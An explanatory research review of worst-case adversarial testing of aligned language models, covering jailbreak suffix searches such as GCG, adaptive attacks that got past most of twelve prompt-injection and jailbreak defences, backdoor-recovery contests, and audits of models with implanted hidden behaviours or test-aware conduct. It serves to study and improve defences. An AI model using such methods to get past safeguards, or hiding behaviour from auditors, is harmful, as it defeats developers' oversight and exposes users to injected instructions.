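# Worst-case adversarial evaluation of aligned AI models: what has and has not been established

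## What a worst-case evaluation asks that an ordinary safety test does not

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in stages. The early stages teach a model to predict text, and leave it about as ready to help someone make poison as bake bread. Later stages teach it to be helpful and to refuse requests that would do serious harm. Here, an aligned model means one that has gone through that later training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment more broadly, as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. The word "propensity" fits because the later training usually leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model and changes how readily the model reveals it.

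A jailbreak is a way for a user to get a model to do what its developer trained or built it to refuse, for instance by wrapping the request in a piece of fiction. In a prompt injection the user is the victim. A third party plants instructions in a web page, an email or a document, and the model reads them while working for somebody else and obeys. This works because a language model receives its instructions and its reading matter through the same channel, a flaw that NIST (2025), the US standards agency, likens to the one behind decades-old attacks on databases. (NIST calls this kind of attack "indirect" prompt injection, because it also uses the term for some attacks by users themselves.)

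Developers respond with safeguards, meaning all the measures meant to keep users from getting harmful help: refusal training, account monitoring and bans, and classifiers. Classifiers are separate models that check inputs or outputs and block those they flag as harmful. Red-teaming is an organised attempt, by people or programs, to make these safeguards fail before real attackers do.

Most safety tests are typical-use evaluations, in which the tester sends the model prompts sampled from ordinary use or taken from a fixed list and counts the bad answers. In a worst-case evaluation, the tester searches, within stated limits, for the inputs on which the model behaves worst. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, given when GPT-4 was the standard example, Nicholas Carlini said that it is fairly easy to make a model look aligned on natural inputs, but that people want alignment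 in the worst case.

### An average and a maximum

Write x for a prompt, including everything else the model reads along with it, and y for an answer. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and compliance on the next. Let M(y|x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and let h(x, y) be a harm score for that answer. In the simplest case h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, though a finer scale could give worse answers higher scores. The expected harm from sending x once is then

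H(x) = Σ M(y|x) · h(x, y), summed over all answers y.

A typical-use evaluation estimates

A = Σ D(x) · H(x), summed over all prompts x,

where D(x) is the share of prompt x in the mix that the tester cares about. A worst-case evaluation is after

W = max H(x), taken over all x in R,

where R is the set of every input that a stated attacker can reach. With the simple 0-or-1 score, A is a failure rate, and W is the chance that the attacker's best prompt works on a single try.

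W does not depend on D. A prompt that ordinary users would almost never type barely affects the average, A, but may determine the maximum, W. If the attacker can send anything an ordinary user can, A is never larger than W. Carlini similarly argued that if an adversary who is trying to cause a failure cannot do it, chance alone will not do it either. A worst-case evaluation therefore also bears on accidents. However, a low A does not imply a low W. FAR.AI's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) recounts how researchers trained an opponent against KataGo, a superhuman Go program, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games.

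The gap seen in Go also appears when language models are tested on refusing harmful requests. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain) on 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. When each request was sent as written and the most likely next word was always chosen, all four models had a measured failure rate of 0%. The requests were then put into 18 known jailbreak templates, and 100 answers were sampled for each combination of request and template. Three of the four models gave at least one harmful answer to every one of the 100 requests.

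That last result deserves some caution, because an automated judge labelled the answers. With 1,800 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand would report at least one false success about 83% of the time, if its errors were independent. In the same experiment, Kapoor and colleagues also estimated H(x) itself, which stray errors affect less. They followed the most likely branches of each model's possible answers and added up the probability of those that ended in harm. On the plain requests, this came to 0.004 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.211 for Mistral-7B, about fifty times as much. Under the most damaging of the 18 templates, Qwen was the worse of the two, at 0.907 compared with 0.782 for Mistral.

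### A thousand tries

Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of attempts, which most people would call a good score. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and n is the number of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.001, this is about 63% for n = 1,000 and 95% for n = 3,000. A program that sends prompts automatically can easily make 3,000 attempts.

Real attempts differ from this, partly because some requests are much easier to get through than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore models each harmful request as having its own chance of success. If nine requests in ten never work and the tenth works 1% of the time, the average is still 0.1%, but 1,000 tries at a request picked at random succeed only about 10% of the time, rather than 63%. The lower figure is little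 reassurance to the developer, because an attacker who wants the tenth request, or who will accept whichever one works, is still almost certain to succeed. If the attacker uses each refusal to revise the next prompt, the attempts are also no longer independent, and 63% may be far too low.

The formula also assumes that one success is enough. The appendix of *The Great Pretender*, a 2026 paper on the randomness of jailbreaks, instead counts a request as broken only if every attempt works. An attack with a 50% chance of success on each try scores 99.9% over ten tries under the first rule and 0.1% under the second. The right rule depends on the harm. Someone who wants one forbidden paragraph needs only one success, while someone who needs forty correct technical answers in a row, and can't tell the wrong ones from the right ones, is closer to the stricter case.

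For some harms, the average is the right measure. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) made a rough estimate of the yearly copyright bill for a platform that handles 3.65 million queries a year. They multiplied the number of queries by the share that look like jailbreaks (about 1%), GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate on copyright-related jailbreaks (0.6%), the chance that an infringement ends in litigation (about 0.2%), and typical damages of about $31,600. The result was on the order of $10,000 a year. Every factor is uncertain, but the method suits the problem because losses of this kind add up and a company can budget for them. The average is not the right measure for help with a pathogen, because a million correct refusals do not make up for one case in which the model gives that help.

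### Who is attacking, and with what

The set R matters most in the formula for W. If the attacker has no limits, the result is uninformative, because anyone who can retrain a model can remove its refusals. Evaluators therefore need a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, what they can see and change, and what resources they have.

NIST's taxonomy covers most of this. An attacker may want to make a system unavailable, make it work against its intended purpose, extract private information, or enable misuse, the category that includes jailbreaks. The attacker may control the prompts, the documents the model reads, some of the training data, or the model itself. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box (full knowledge of the system, including its parameters) through gray-box to black-box (almost none). Access can vary even among attackers who can only send prompts,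 because some services also report the probability of each word, which gives an attacker more to work with. An evaluation has to add the attack budget to this list, whether in queries, computing power, money or expert hours. A claim that a model resisted attack means very little without these details.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) specifies an attacker who sends a single text prompt to a black-box system, sees the answer, and gets no chance to adapt. The benchmark tested eight open-weight systems on 264 hazardous prompts, first in plain form and then reworked with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% with the plain prompts to 18.65% with the reworked ones.

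The 18.65% figure is also an average, this time over hostile prompts, rather than the worst case. Three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. A worst-case measure could not fall in this way, because an attacker who can disguise a request can also send it undisguised, so W can never be lower than the harm from the plain version. Maple and colleagues suggest possible causes for the drop, including real robustness, errors by the automated evaluator, systems that could not understand the reworked prompts, and systems that refuse anything resembling a jailbreak.

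### Lists, searches and complete coverage

The MLCommons benchmark uses a fixed list of attacks, which its designers choose beforehand and which don't change in response to what a model does. In an adaptive search, the attacker uses the model's answers to choose the next prompt. An exhaustive analysis covers every input in R, so it yields either W itself or a guaranteed upper bound on W.

Fixed lists are easy to run and repeat, which makes them useful for comparing models. They can also make a defence look much stronger than it is, as researchers found when they retested twelve published defences with attacks that adapt to the defence. Most AI safety benchmarks still rely on fixed lists. Yu and colleagues, whose review first appeared in January 2026, classed 170 of 210 benchmarks (81%) as testing only known risks with triggers set in advance, such as stock jailbreak prompts. Another 33 search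 for new instances of a known problem, for example by mutating prompts automatically. Of all 210, about 89% run on fixed data and 68% test only single exchanges.

Most of the benchmarks also don't measure severity. In 166 of the 210, the main or only result is the proportion of passes and fails. In the notation above, h can only be 0 or 1, so a mildly improper answer can count as much as a usable weapon recipe. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish degrees of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their cutoffs.

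Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and call their counts indicative. The counts cover published benchmarks but not developers' private red-teaming, so they do not show that four-fifths of all safety testing leaves out determined attackers. The review's advice to treat benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on deployment risk is sound for the worst case, but it can be wrong about how often a model fails in everyday use. In the copyright estimate, for example, the 0.6% failure rate applies to jailbreak prompts, which make up only about 1% of traffic.

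An adaptive search gets closer to W, but it gives only a lower bound. Kapoor and colleagues express the result of a search as the largest H(x) among the prompts that an attacker has considered within q queries, which can rise but never fall as q grows. A successful attack therefore proves a weakness, provided the judge labelled the answer correctly. A search that finds nothing does not rule out weaknesses that a different search or a larger budget might find.

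Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a FAR.AI report, looked for universal jailbreaks, which they define as methods that work on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains, such as biological threats or cyberattacks. Of 1,000 randomly assembled attacks, 63 qualified as universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 500 attacks that an experienced red-teamer put together, 385 qualified on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither set contained a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

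The tests showed that Grok and Gemini had such weaknesses in July 2026. The lack of successful attacks on Claude and GPT is also evidence of their robustness, since the same attacks worked on the other two models. But the building blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. If the 1,000 random attacks were a fair sample of those combinations, finding no success among them rules out, at 95% confidence, only a success rate above roughly 0.3%, so about 300,000 combinations could still work. Timm and colleagues also left out every method that adapts to its target, though they note that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models. They write that the result "does not guarantee security".

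Complete coverage would remove the asymmetry, but there are too many possible prompts and answers to check one by one. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments) can produce about 10⁴⁷ different answers that are just ten tokens long. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of a thousand tokens. Mathematical proofs can sometimes cover every input without listing them, but only within narrow limits.

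The remaining option is search, and the value of a failed search depends on how good the searcher was. For image classifiers, which researchers have studied for longer, Carlini described a standard method of repeatedly adjusting the pixels in whatever direction most increases the model's error. This method does not transfer directly to text, because words are discrete and nobody has a formula that equals 1 exactly when an answer is harmful. Carlini claimed to be able to tell within two days whether a defence for image classifiers worked, but doubted that anyone knew how to do the same for a language model.

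## The 2023 study that asked whether attacks were strong enough to judge aligned models

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (June 2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues ran two leading automated text attacks against an aligned chatbot, and both almost always failed. They then tested the same attacks on problems they knew had solutions. The attacks failed on most of those too, so their failure against the chatbot was poor evidence that it was safe.

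### Why text is harder to search than images

The standard attack on image classifiers adjusts the pixels step by step. It uses the gradient, which measures how the model's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Pixels can change by tiny amounts, so the result is a valid image at every step.

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and an attacker who has the model's parameters can compute a gradient for those numbers. But only a few tens of thousands of these lists correspond to actual tokens. A small change to the list for "dog" produces a list that matches no token, and rounding to the nearest token usually gives "dog" again. A large change may reach a different token, but the gradient describes the effect of small changes and doesn't reliably predict the effect of large ones.

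Nor can the attacker try everything, since even 20 free tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 allow about 10⁹⁰ combinations.

### Two explanations for a failed attack

Carlini and colleagues tested two attacks on three models. ARCA searches over tokens directly, while GBDA searches a smoothed version of the problem and converts the result back into tokens. Of the models, GPT-2 had no chat or safety training, a version of LLaMA had only chat training, and Vicuna, which is based on LLaMA, had further training to prevent harmful output. The attacker could insert up to 30 tokens into a user's message in an otherwise harmless conversation. An attack succeeded if the model produced a chosen toxic phrase of one to three tokens.

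When the attacker's tokens came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, 61% on LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna, while GBDA succeeded 16%, 10% and 1% of the time. The low rates on Vicuna may not be due to safety training, because ARCA also scored low on LLaMA, which had none, when the attacker's tokens came before the question. In that position it succeeded 2% of the time on LLaMA and 6% on Vicuna. The attack seems to have worked less well when its tokens were further from the answer.

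In a talk about this work, *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?*, Carlini gave two possible reasons for the low success rates: "The attack is bad" or "The alignment worked". Repeating the same attack wouldn't show which is right, since we would expect more failures in either case.

### Test cases with a known answer

A way to separate the two already existed for image classifiers. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) took 13 published defences and gave each a known weakness. In the basic version of the test, they retrained only the last layer of the defended network to distinguish slightly altered copies of an image from copies altered as much as the rules allowed. This guaranteed that a successful attack existed, because some permitted alterations would always change the classifier's answer. They then ran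 each defence's original attack on the modified defence and required it to succeed at least 95% of the time.

The original attacks for 11 of the 13 defences fell short. One found the planted weakness in only 4% of cases because of a mistake in the evaluation code. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the mistake and lengthened the search, the attack found the weakness every time. When they ran the repaired attack on the real defence, its accuracy under attack dropped from the roughly 60% its designers had reported to 1% or less.

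Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for an evaluation to be reliable. Two flawed evaluations passed it. One passed because its attack was sound, although its users had aimed it at the wrong label. The other passed because the planted weakness was too easy to find.

Carlini and colleagues adapted the idea to text by brute force. They took short passages from Wikipedia, put up to a million different token sequences in front of each, and recorded which token the model produced next. They kept the passages whose continuation was nearly always the same. For instance, GPT-2 almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but an opening bracket just before the name can make it close the bracket instead. The rare continuation became the target, and the attack had to find any sequence that produced it. Carlini and colleagues chose targets with a probability of about one in a million and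 let the attacker control between 2 and 20 tokens.

ARCA solved 11.1% of these cases and GBDA solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, they reached 30.6% and 9.5%.

The test was limited because its targets were harmless and Carlini and colleagues built the cases only on GPT-2, since brute force on larger models required too much computation. They argued that attacks which fail on GPT-2 are unlikely to do better on aligned models, which are harder to attack. That is reasonable, but the exact figure of 11.1% does not apply to Vicuna. ARCA had produced toxic phrases from GPT-2 up to 84% of the time, so the known-answer cases were much harder than the original task on the same model. Zimmermann and colleagues had warned that a test can be hard enough to make a good attack look weak, and advised comparing the attack with random guessing. If each guess has a one-in-a-million chance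 of success, a million random guesses will hit the target about 63% of the time, so these cases were difficult but solvable. The results support the modest conclusion that ARCA and GBDA often miss solutions that exist, which was enough for the study's purpose.

### How much a failed attack should count

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for this. Let q₁ be the chance that an attack succeeds if the model is unsafe, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds if the model is acceptably safe. After n independent failures, the odds that the model is unsafe should be multiplied by

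[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is unsafe, and the attack never works on a safe model, so q₀ is 0. If the attack finds 11.1% of existing weaknesses, one failure lowers the evaluator's estimate to about 47%. If it finds 95% of them, one failure lowers the estimate to about 5%. The evaluator sees a failed attack in both cases, and can't know which conclusion to draw without an estimate of q₁.

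That estimate comes from known-answer cases. Kaur calls these positive controls and defines one as a reference model known to have the capability under test. Repeating a weak attack helps only if the repetitions are independent. Kaur counts a hundred prompts from an expert as one trial if each prompt is based on the answer to the last. A search method may also miss the same weakness on every run.

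### Images, and a conjecture about text

The known-answer tests showed that the attacks were weak, but left open whether the aligned models were vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues got evidence on this from models that accept images. These models convert an image into lists of numbers like those that represent words, and pass them to the language model along with the text. An attacker can therefore follow the gradient from the model's answer back to the pixels.

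The study attacked three systems that accept images, one of them in two versions. Each attack started from a random image and ran for at most 500 steps, and every attack produced the chosen toxic output. One of the systems, Mini GPT-4, contained the Vicuna model with its parameters unchanged, and text attacks had succeeded on Vicuna at most 8% of the time.

The image attacks made it hard to believe that safety training had removed the harmful behaviour, but they did not show that any text could trigger it. An image can give the model lists of numbers that match no word, so images might put the model into states that text cannot. Carlini and colleagues therefore only conjectured that a better text attack might draw harmful output from an aligned model. They also asked that future attacks pass their known-answer tests before anyone treats them as reliable.

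### Confirmation in July 2023

About a month later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, by Zou, Wang and a team that included Carlini and Nasr (2023), introduced a better attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG looks for a string of tokens to add after a harmful request. It uses the gradient only to shortlist promising token swaps, then runs the model on a sample of them and keeps the one that works best. Every candidate consists of real tokens, so the attack never has to round a point between word embeddings to the nearest word. It aims only to make the model begin its answer by agreeing to the request, since a model that has begun that way tends to carry on.

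With 20 adjustable tokens and 500 rounds of search, GCG made Vicuna produce an exact harmful string in 88% of cases and Llama-2-Chat in 57%. AutoPrompt, a similar method from 2020, succeeded in 25% and 3% of cases, and GBDA succeeded in none on either model. A single suffix that Zou and colleagues tuned on 25 harmful requests worked on 98% of 100 new requests for Vicuna and 84% for Llama-2-Chat.

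The new search was only part of the reason for this. AutoPrompt, an older search, also reached a 98% success rate on Vicuna when given the same aim of making the model begin its reply agreeably, though it reached only 35% on Llama-2-Chat. GBDA scored only 6% on Vicuna and 0% on Llama-2-Chat in that test, so an evaluator who relied on it would have called both models robust.

Zou and colleagues then tested suffixes they had tuned on small open models on commercial systems, whose parameters they could not see. The table gives the share of 388 harmful requests that succeeded, first without suffixes and then with them. In the second column, a request counts as a success if at least one suffix worked.

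| Model | Plain request | With suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 66.0% |

Zou and colleagues suggest that the suffixes worked so well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which would make Vicuna a rough stand-in for ChatGPT. That can't be the full explanation, given the results for PaLM 2 and Claude 1.

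The 2.1% for Claude 2 needs the same care as the Vicuna results from June. It shows that suffixes tuned on other models rarely worked on Claude 2. It does not show how Claude 2 would have held up against an attack tuned on Claude 2 itself, and Zou and colleagues could raise the success rate on Claude models by adding a preparatory step to the conversation. On GPT-3.5, one of the team spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed, and got nearly all of them through. (Later searches and human attackers that adapted to particular defences went further still.)

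The conjecture was right, and a working attack was enough to confirm it without calibration. Calibration matters when an attack fails, as GCG sometimes does. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) examines why ordinary GCG does not break SecAlign, a defence against prompt injection that an attack designed around the model's architecture can break.

### Planted weaknesses since 2023

Very little published work from 2025 or 2026 calibrates attacks on current models in this way. No study appears to have planted a jailbreak in a leading commercial model and reported how often an evaluator's attack found it. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build reference models that could serve as positive controls, but that almost none publish the detection rates.

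The closest recent equivalent to the 2023 test is in *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents wrote new attack programs. It ran 33 published attacks on a task with a known solution: make a small open model output ten random tokens, using fifteen free tokens. The task is solvable because the target and an instruction to repeat it both fit in the input. *Claudini* reports loss instead of a pass rate, and a loss of zero would mean that the model is certain to produce the target. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the best published attack scored about 4.0 with default settings, and the best after tuning scored about 2.2. The agents' best programs reached about 0.25. Only one agent, GPT-5.5, noticed the easy solution, and it scored 0.04.

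The agents' better programs also did better on a realistic task. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the best program succeeded every time, while the best older method succeeded 82% of the time. But the GPT-5.5 program that used the shortcut did worse than the older method on this task, despite its near-perfect score on the known-answer task. Zimmermann and colleagues had found the same problem with image attacks, where passing the test did not guarantee a good evaluation.

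Capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles with a hidden solution, also have known answers. *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) gave language models 70 challenges that required breaking into AI systems. Leading models solved an average of 49% of the prompt-injection challenges, but even the best model solved fewer than 26% of those that involved exploiting a system or extracting information about a model's training data. Puzzle scores may overstate a model's ability, however. *Claudini* cites an earlier benchmark in which the best AI agent broke 75% of the image defences written as puzzles but only 21% of those taken from real research.

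Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, describe a contest to find backdoors, which were secret phrases planted in five Llama-2 models to switch off their safety training. Of the 12 teams, one recovered one phrase exactly and a second phrase except for its last character. The top two teams did well by comparing the five models, which an attacker can seldom do in practice. On one model, the winning team found a phrase that worked better than the planted one and shared no token with it. A search can therefore find a real weakness while missing the planted one, so the rate of exact recovery understates how well a search works.

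Work on hidden behaviours in 2026 has mostly tested auditing tools rather than jailbreaks. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models with implanted behaviours, such as flattery, that the models do not disclose when asked. How often audits succeeded depended heavily on how the behaviour was implanted. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one scanning method's assumption that a model's trigger will appear in text it generates freely. Only one of 512 samples was related to the planted trigger, and it would not have activated the behaviour.

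None of this shows how much weight to give a failed attack on a current commercial chatbot. In FAR.AI's tests of July 2026, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro partly served as positive controls, because attacks that failed on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol worked on them. But as Zimmermann and colleagues stress, the strength of an attack depends on the defence it faces, and Grok does not have Claude's defences. A closer control would be a copy of Claude with the same safeguards and one deliberate weakness. Outsiders can't make such a copy, but Anthropic could make one and give it to red-teamers alongside the real model without telling them which was which. Even then, Kaur notes, if the model behaves differently when it detects a test, the rate at which red-teamers find the weakness in the copy could overstate how often they would find one in the original.

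## Twelve published defences retested by attackers who adapt

An evaluator who can't plant a known weakness can still learn more from a failed attack if the attack was adaptive, meaning designed or tuned against the particular defence under test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks against 12 published defences for language models and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the paper later appeared at USENIX Security 2026.

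### The precedent in image recognition

Researchers had already retested defences for image classifiers in this way. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, all supposed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the system. Seven relied on disrupting the gradient that attackers follow, for example by including a step with no usable gradient or by adding randomness.

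The images that fooled the classifier still existed, but the standard attack could no longer find them. When a defence included a step with no gradient, Athalye and colleagues ran that step as normal, then calculated the gradient as if it were a simpler, similar step. For defences that used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly, while staying within the limits the designers had set for attackers.

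Adversarial training, which did not rely on spoiled gradients, resisted the attacks better. It generates attacks on the model throughout training and teaches the model to classify the altered images correctly. A model trained this way classified 47% of images correctly under attack, compared with 0% for four of the broken defences.

The obvious remedy was for designers to run adaptive attacks themselves. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that almost no defences were tested this way in 2017, a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. They still broke all 13 recent defences they examined. Designers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. The attacks that worked needed no new techniques and were simpler than those the designers had tried. But no single attack would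 have beaten all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

Designers of language-model defences then fell back to a lower standard of testing. According to Nasr and colleagues, they mostly used fixed lists of old attack prompts, or ran a general-purpose attack such as GCG unchanged and with little computation. In March 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already got past eight prompt-injection defences more than half the time, though they used two small open models and gave the attacker full access to them (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*).

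### One loop and four kinds of attacker

Every attack in the study by Nasr and colleagues follows the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidate inputs, scores them by trying them on the defended system, selects the most promising, and updates the method that produces the next batch. The study used four versions of this loop:

- **Gradient methods**, here GCG, are unreliable for text in the view of Nasr and colleagues, who used them on only one defence.
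- **Reinforcement learning** trains a language model to be the attacker. For each test case, a model without safety training held 32 separate sessions of five attempts each, and saw the response and score after every attempt. Training then adjusted its parameters in favour of whatever had scored well. The attacker was also given the part of each paper that explained how the defence worked.
- **Search** leaves the attacking model's parameters alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts, and another model graded the results from 1 to 10, because a plain pass or fail would not show which failures came close. The program kept a varied pool of good attempts and stopped after at most 800 queries.
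- **People** wrote and revised attacks by hand in a public contest.

This partly achieves the automation that Tramèr and colleagues had ruled out. But people still had to choose the attack for each defence, and the reinforcement-learning attack needed scoring rules suited to each one.

Nasr and colleagues consider three levels of access: white-box, black-box with output probabilities, and black-box with the output alone. At every level, they assume the attacker has plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether each defence works at all, rather than how hard it is to break. In their view, a defence that attackers can break in 24 hours on a cluster of ordinary GPUs should not count as secure.

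### What happened to the defences

The 12 defences fall into four groups. Prompting defences add wording around the user's request. Spotlighting uses special markers to set trusted text apart, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after the untrusted material. Training defences fine-tune the model on examples of attacks. Filtering defences use a classifier to block suspicious text.

The fourth group of defences relies on a secret. In Data Sentinel, a detector model is told to repeat a hidden key and ignore the incoming text. If it fails to repeat the key, that suggests the text contains an injection. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction to take it probably came from the material the agent was reading.

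The table covers the ten defences against prompt injection. The figures for StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and Data Sentinel under fixed attacks come from their designers. The rest come from Nasr and colleagues, who used a stock attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks. The prompting defences were protecting Meta-SecAlign, and the filters and MELON were protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro.

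| Type | Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | 1% | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | 4% | 99% |
| Training | StruQ | near zero | 100% |
| Training | Meta-SecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI | 15% | 90% |
| Filtering | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| Filtering | Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
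| Secret marker | Data Sentinel | near zero | over 80% |
| Secret marker | MELON | 0% | 89% |

For Data Sentinel, the last column shows the model's accuracy on the task that the attacker substituted for the user's. The other two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks. RPO adds an automatically optimised prompt, and Circuit Breakers trains the model. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers.

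The rise in attack success from about 1% to above 95% makes the prompting defences look stronger than they were, because most of the initial resistance came from the model, Meta-SecAlign, which was already trained against prompt injection. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two defences gave hardly any protection even against the stock attack, which succeeded 30% of the time with no defence, 28% with Spotlighting and 21% with Prompt Sandwiching. The adaptive search raised these rates to 100%, 99% and 95%.

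GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack. The stock attack never worked on it, with or without a defence. The search succeeded 75% of the time on the undefended model, and between 47% (with Spotlighting) and 81% (with Protect AI) on the defended versions. Nasr and colleagues believe that a search with a larger budget would also succeed against GPT-5 Mini at a high rate, but they did not test this.

PIGuard was the most resistant of the filters, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without a defence. A filter can stop more attacks by blocking more of everything, so it's unclear how much of PIGuard's resistance would remain if someone tuned it for practical use.

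The MELON results best indicate how much knowing the defence helps an attacker. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON. With a full description of it, the search soon found instructions that took effect only in the real run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

These percentages cannot be used to rank the defences, because the benchmarks, models and attacks varied and automated scoring adds noise. Most of the 12 were research proposals, although Model Armor is a Google product. Nasr and colleagues tested the defences one at a time. They mention that their attacks also got past combinations of detectors, but their main results are weak evidence about a commercial service that layers several safeguards and can ban accounts.

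Nasr and colleagues also left out defences such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted material. The attacks would necessarily have failed in most of the chosen scenarios, because the planted text could not change the plan. They point out that these defences suit only some tasks and make agents less useful. That is a fair reason to treat them separately, but the finding that all twelve tested defences failed does not cover a design with a structural reason to work.

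Evidence on related designs is thin. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, which checks each of an agent's actions against fixed rules outside the model. Progent cut the success rate of stock attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. But the adaptive attack was a single handwritten template tested on a weak model, and Narisetty and colleagues say a stronger, optimised attack remains untested.

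### Five hundred people with a text box

Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and the more than 500 entrants together beat every challenge. Entrants wrote text that an agent would come across during a task, then watched how the agent reacted. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

Most submissions failed. Only 0.2% to 0.3% worked against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, but that was enough for entrants collectively to beat the challenge. Submissions worked more often against some defended models than against undefended ones. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% worked with Spotlighting, compared with 28.8% without it. This is weak evidence that Spotlighting does harm, because entrants chose how much effort to put into each challenge and many were beginners.

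Both people and the search program attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the program succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people, since many of them worked on each scenario independently and the program had a single run. Of the three entrants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program. These results support using many attackers, but don't show that a typical person beats the program.

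### Is an attacker without limits realistic?

A common complaint about adaptive evaluation is that it assumes more access and computing power than real attackers have. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes this case for network intrusion detection systems, since outsiders can't see such a system's gradients and usually can't query it. The paper also cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no concrete evidence that a real attacker had ever used gradients to evade such a system.

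The point about gradients hardly affects the results for language models. Nasr and colleagues used gradients only against RPO, where reinforcement learning did slightly better without them. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) later compared attacks with and without gradients on a small open model. A search that used only the model's responses succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 24.1% for GCG, which uses gradients.

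In scenarios where the search attacks succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was only 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. But Nasr and colleagues did not report how much money or working time the attacks took, so a company can't use the study to estimate how expensive its own system would be to break.

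The objection is stronger for feedback. The search program received the agent's response to each attempt and, for the filters, the classifier's confidence score. Someone who plants instructions on a web page may see neither. They could practise on a different model, but Hofer and colleagues found that attacks built on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. Even searching directly against GPT-5 succeeded only about 5% of the time. Limiting what attackers can observe may therefore offer some protection, though less when they can buy access to the same product and practise on it.

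### What changes after the first round

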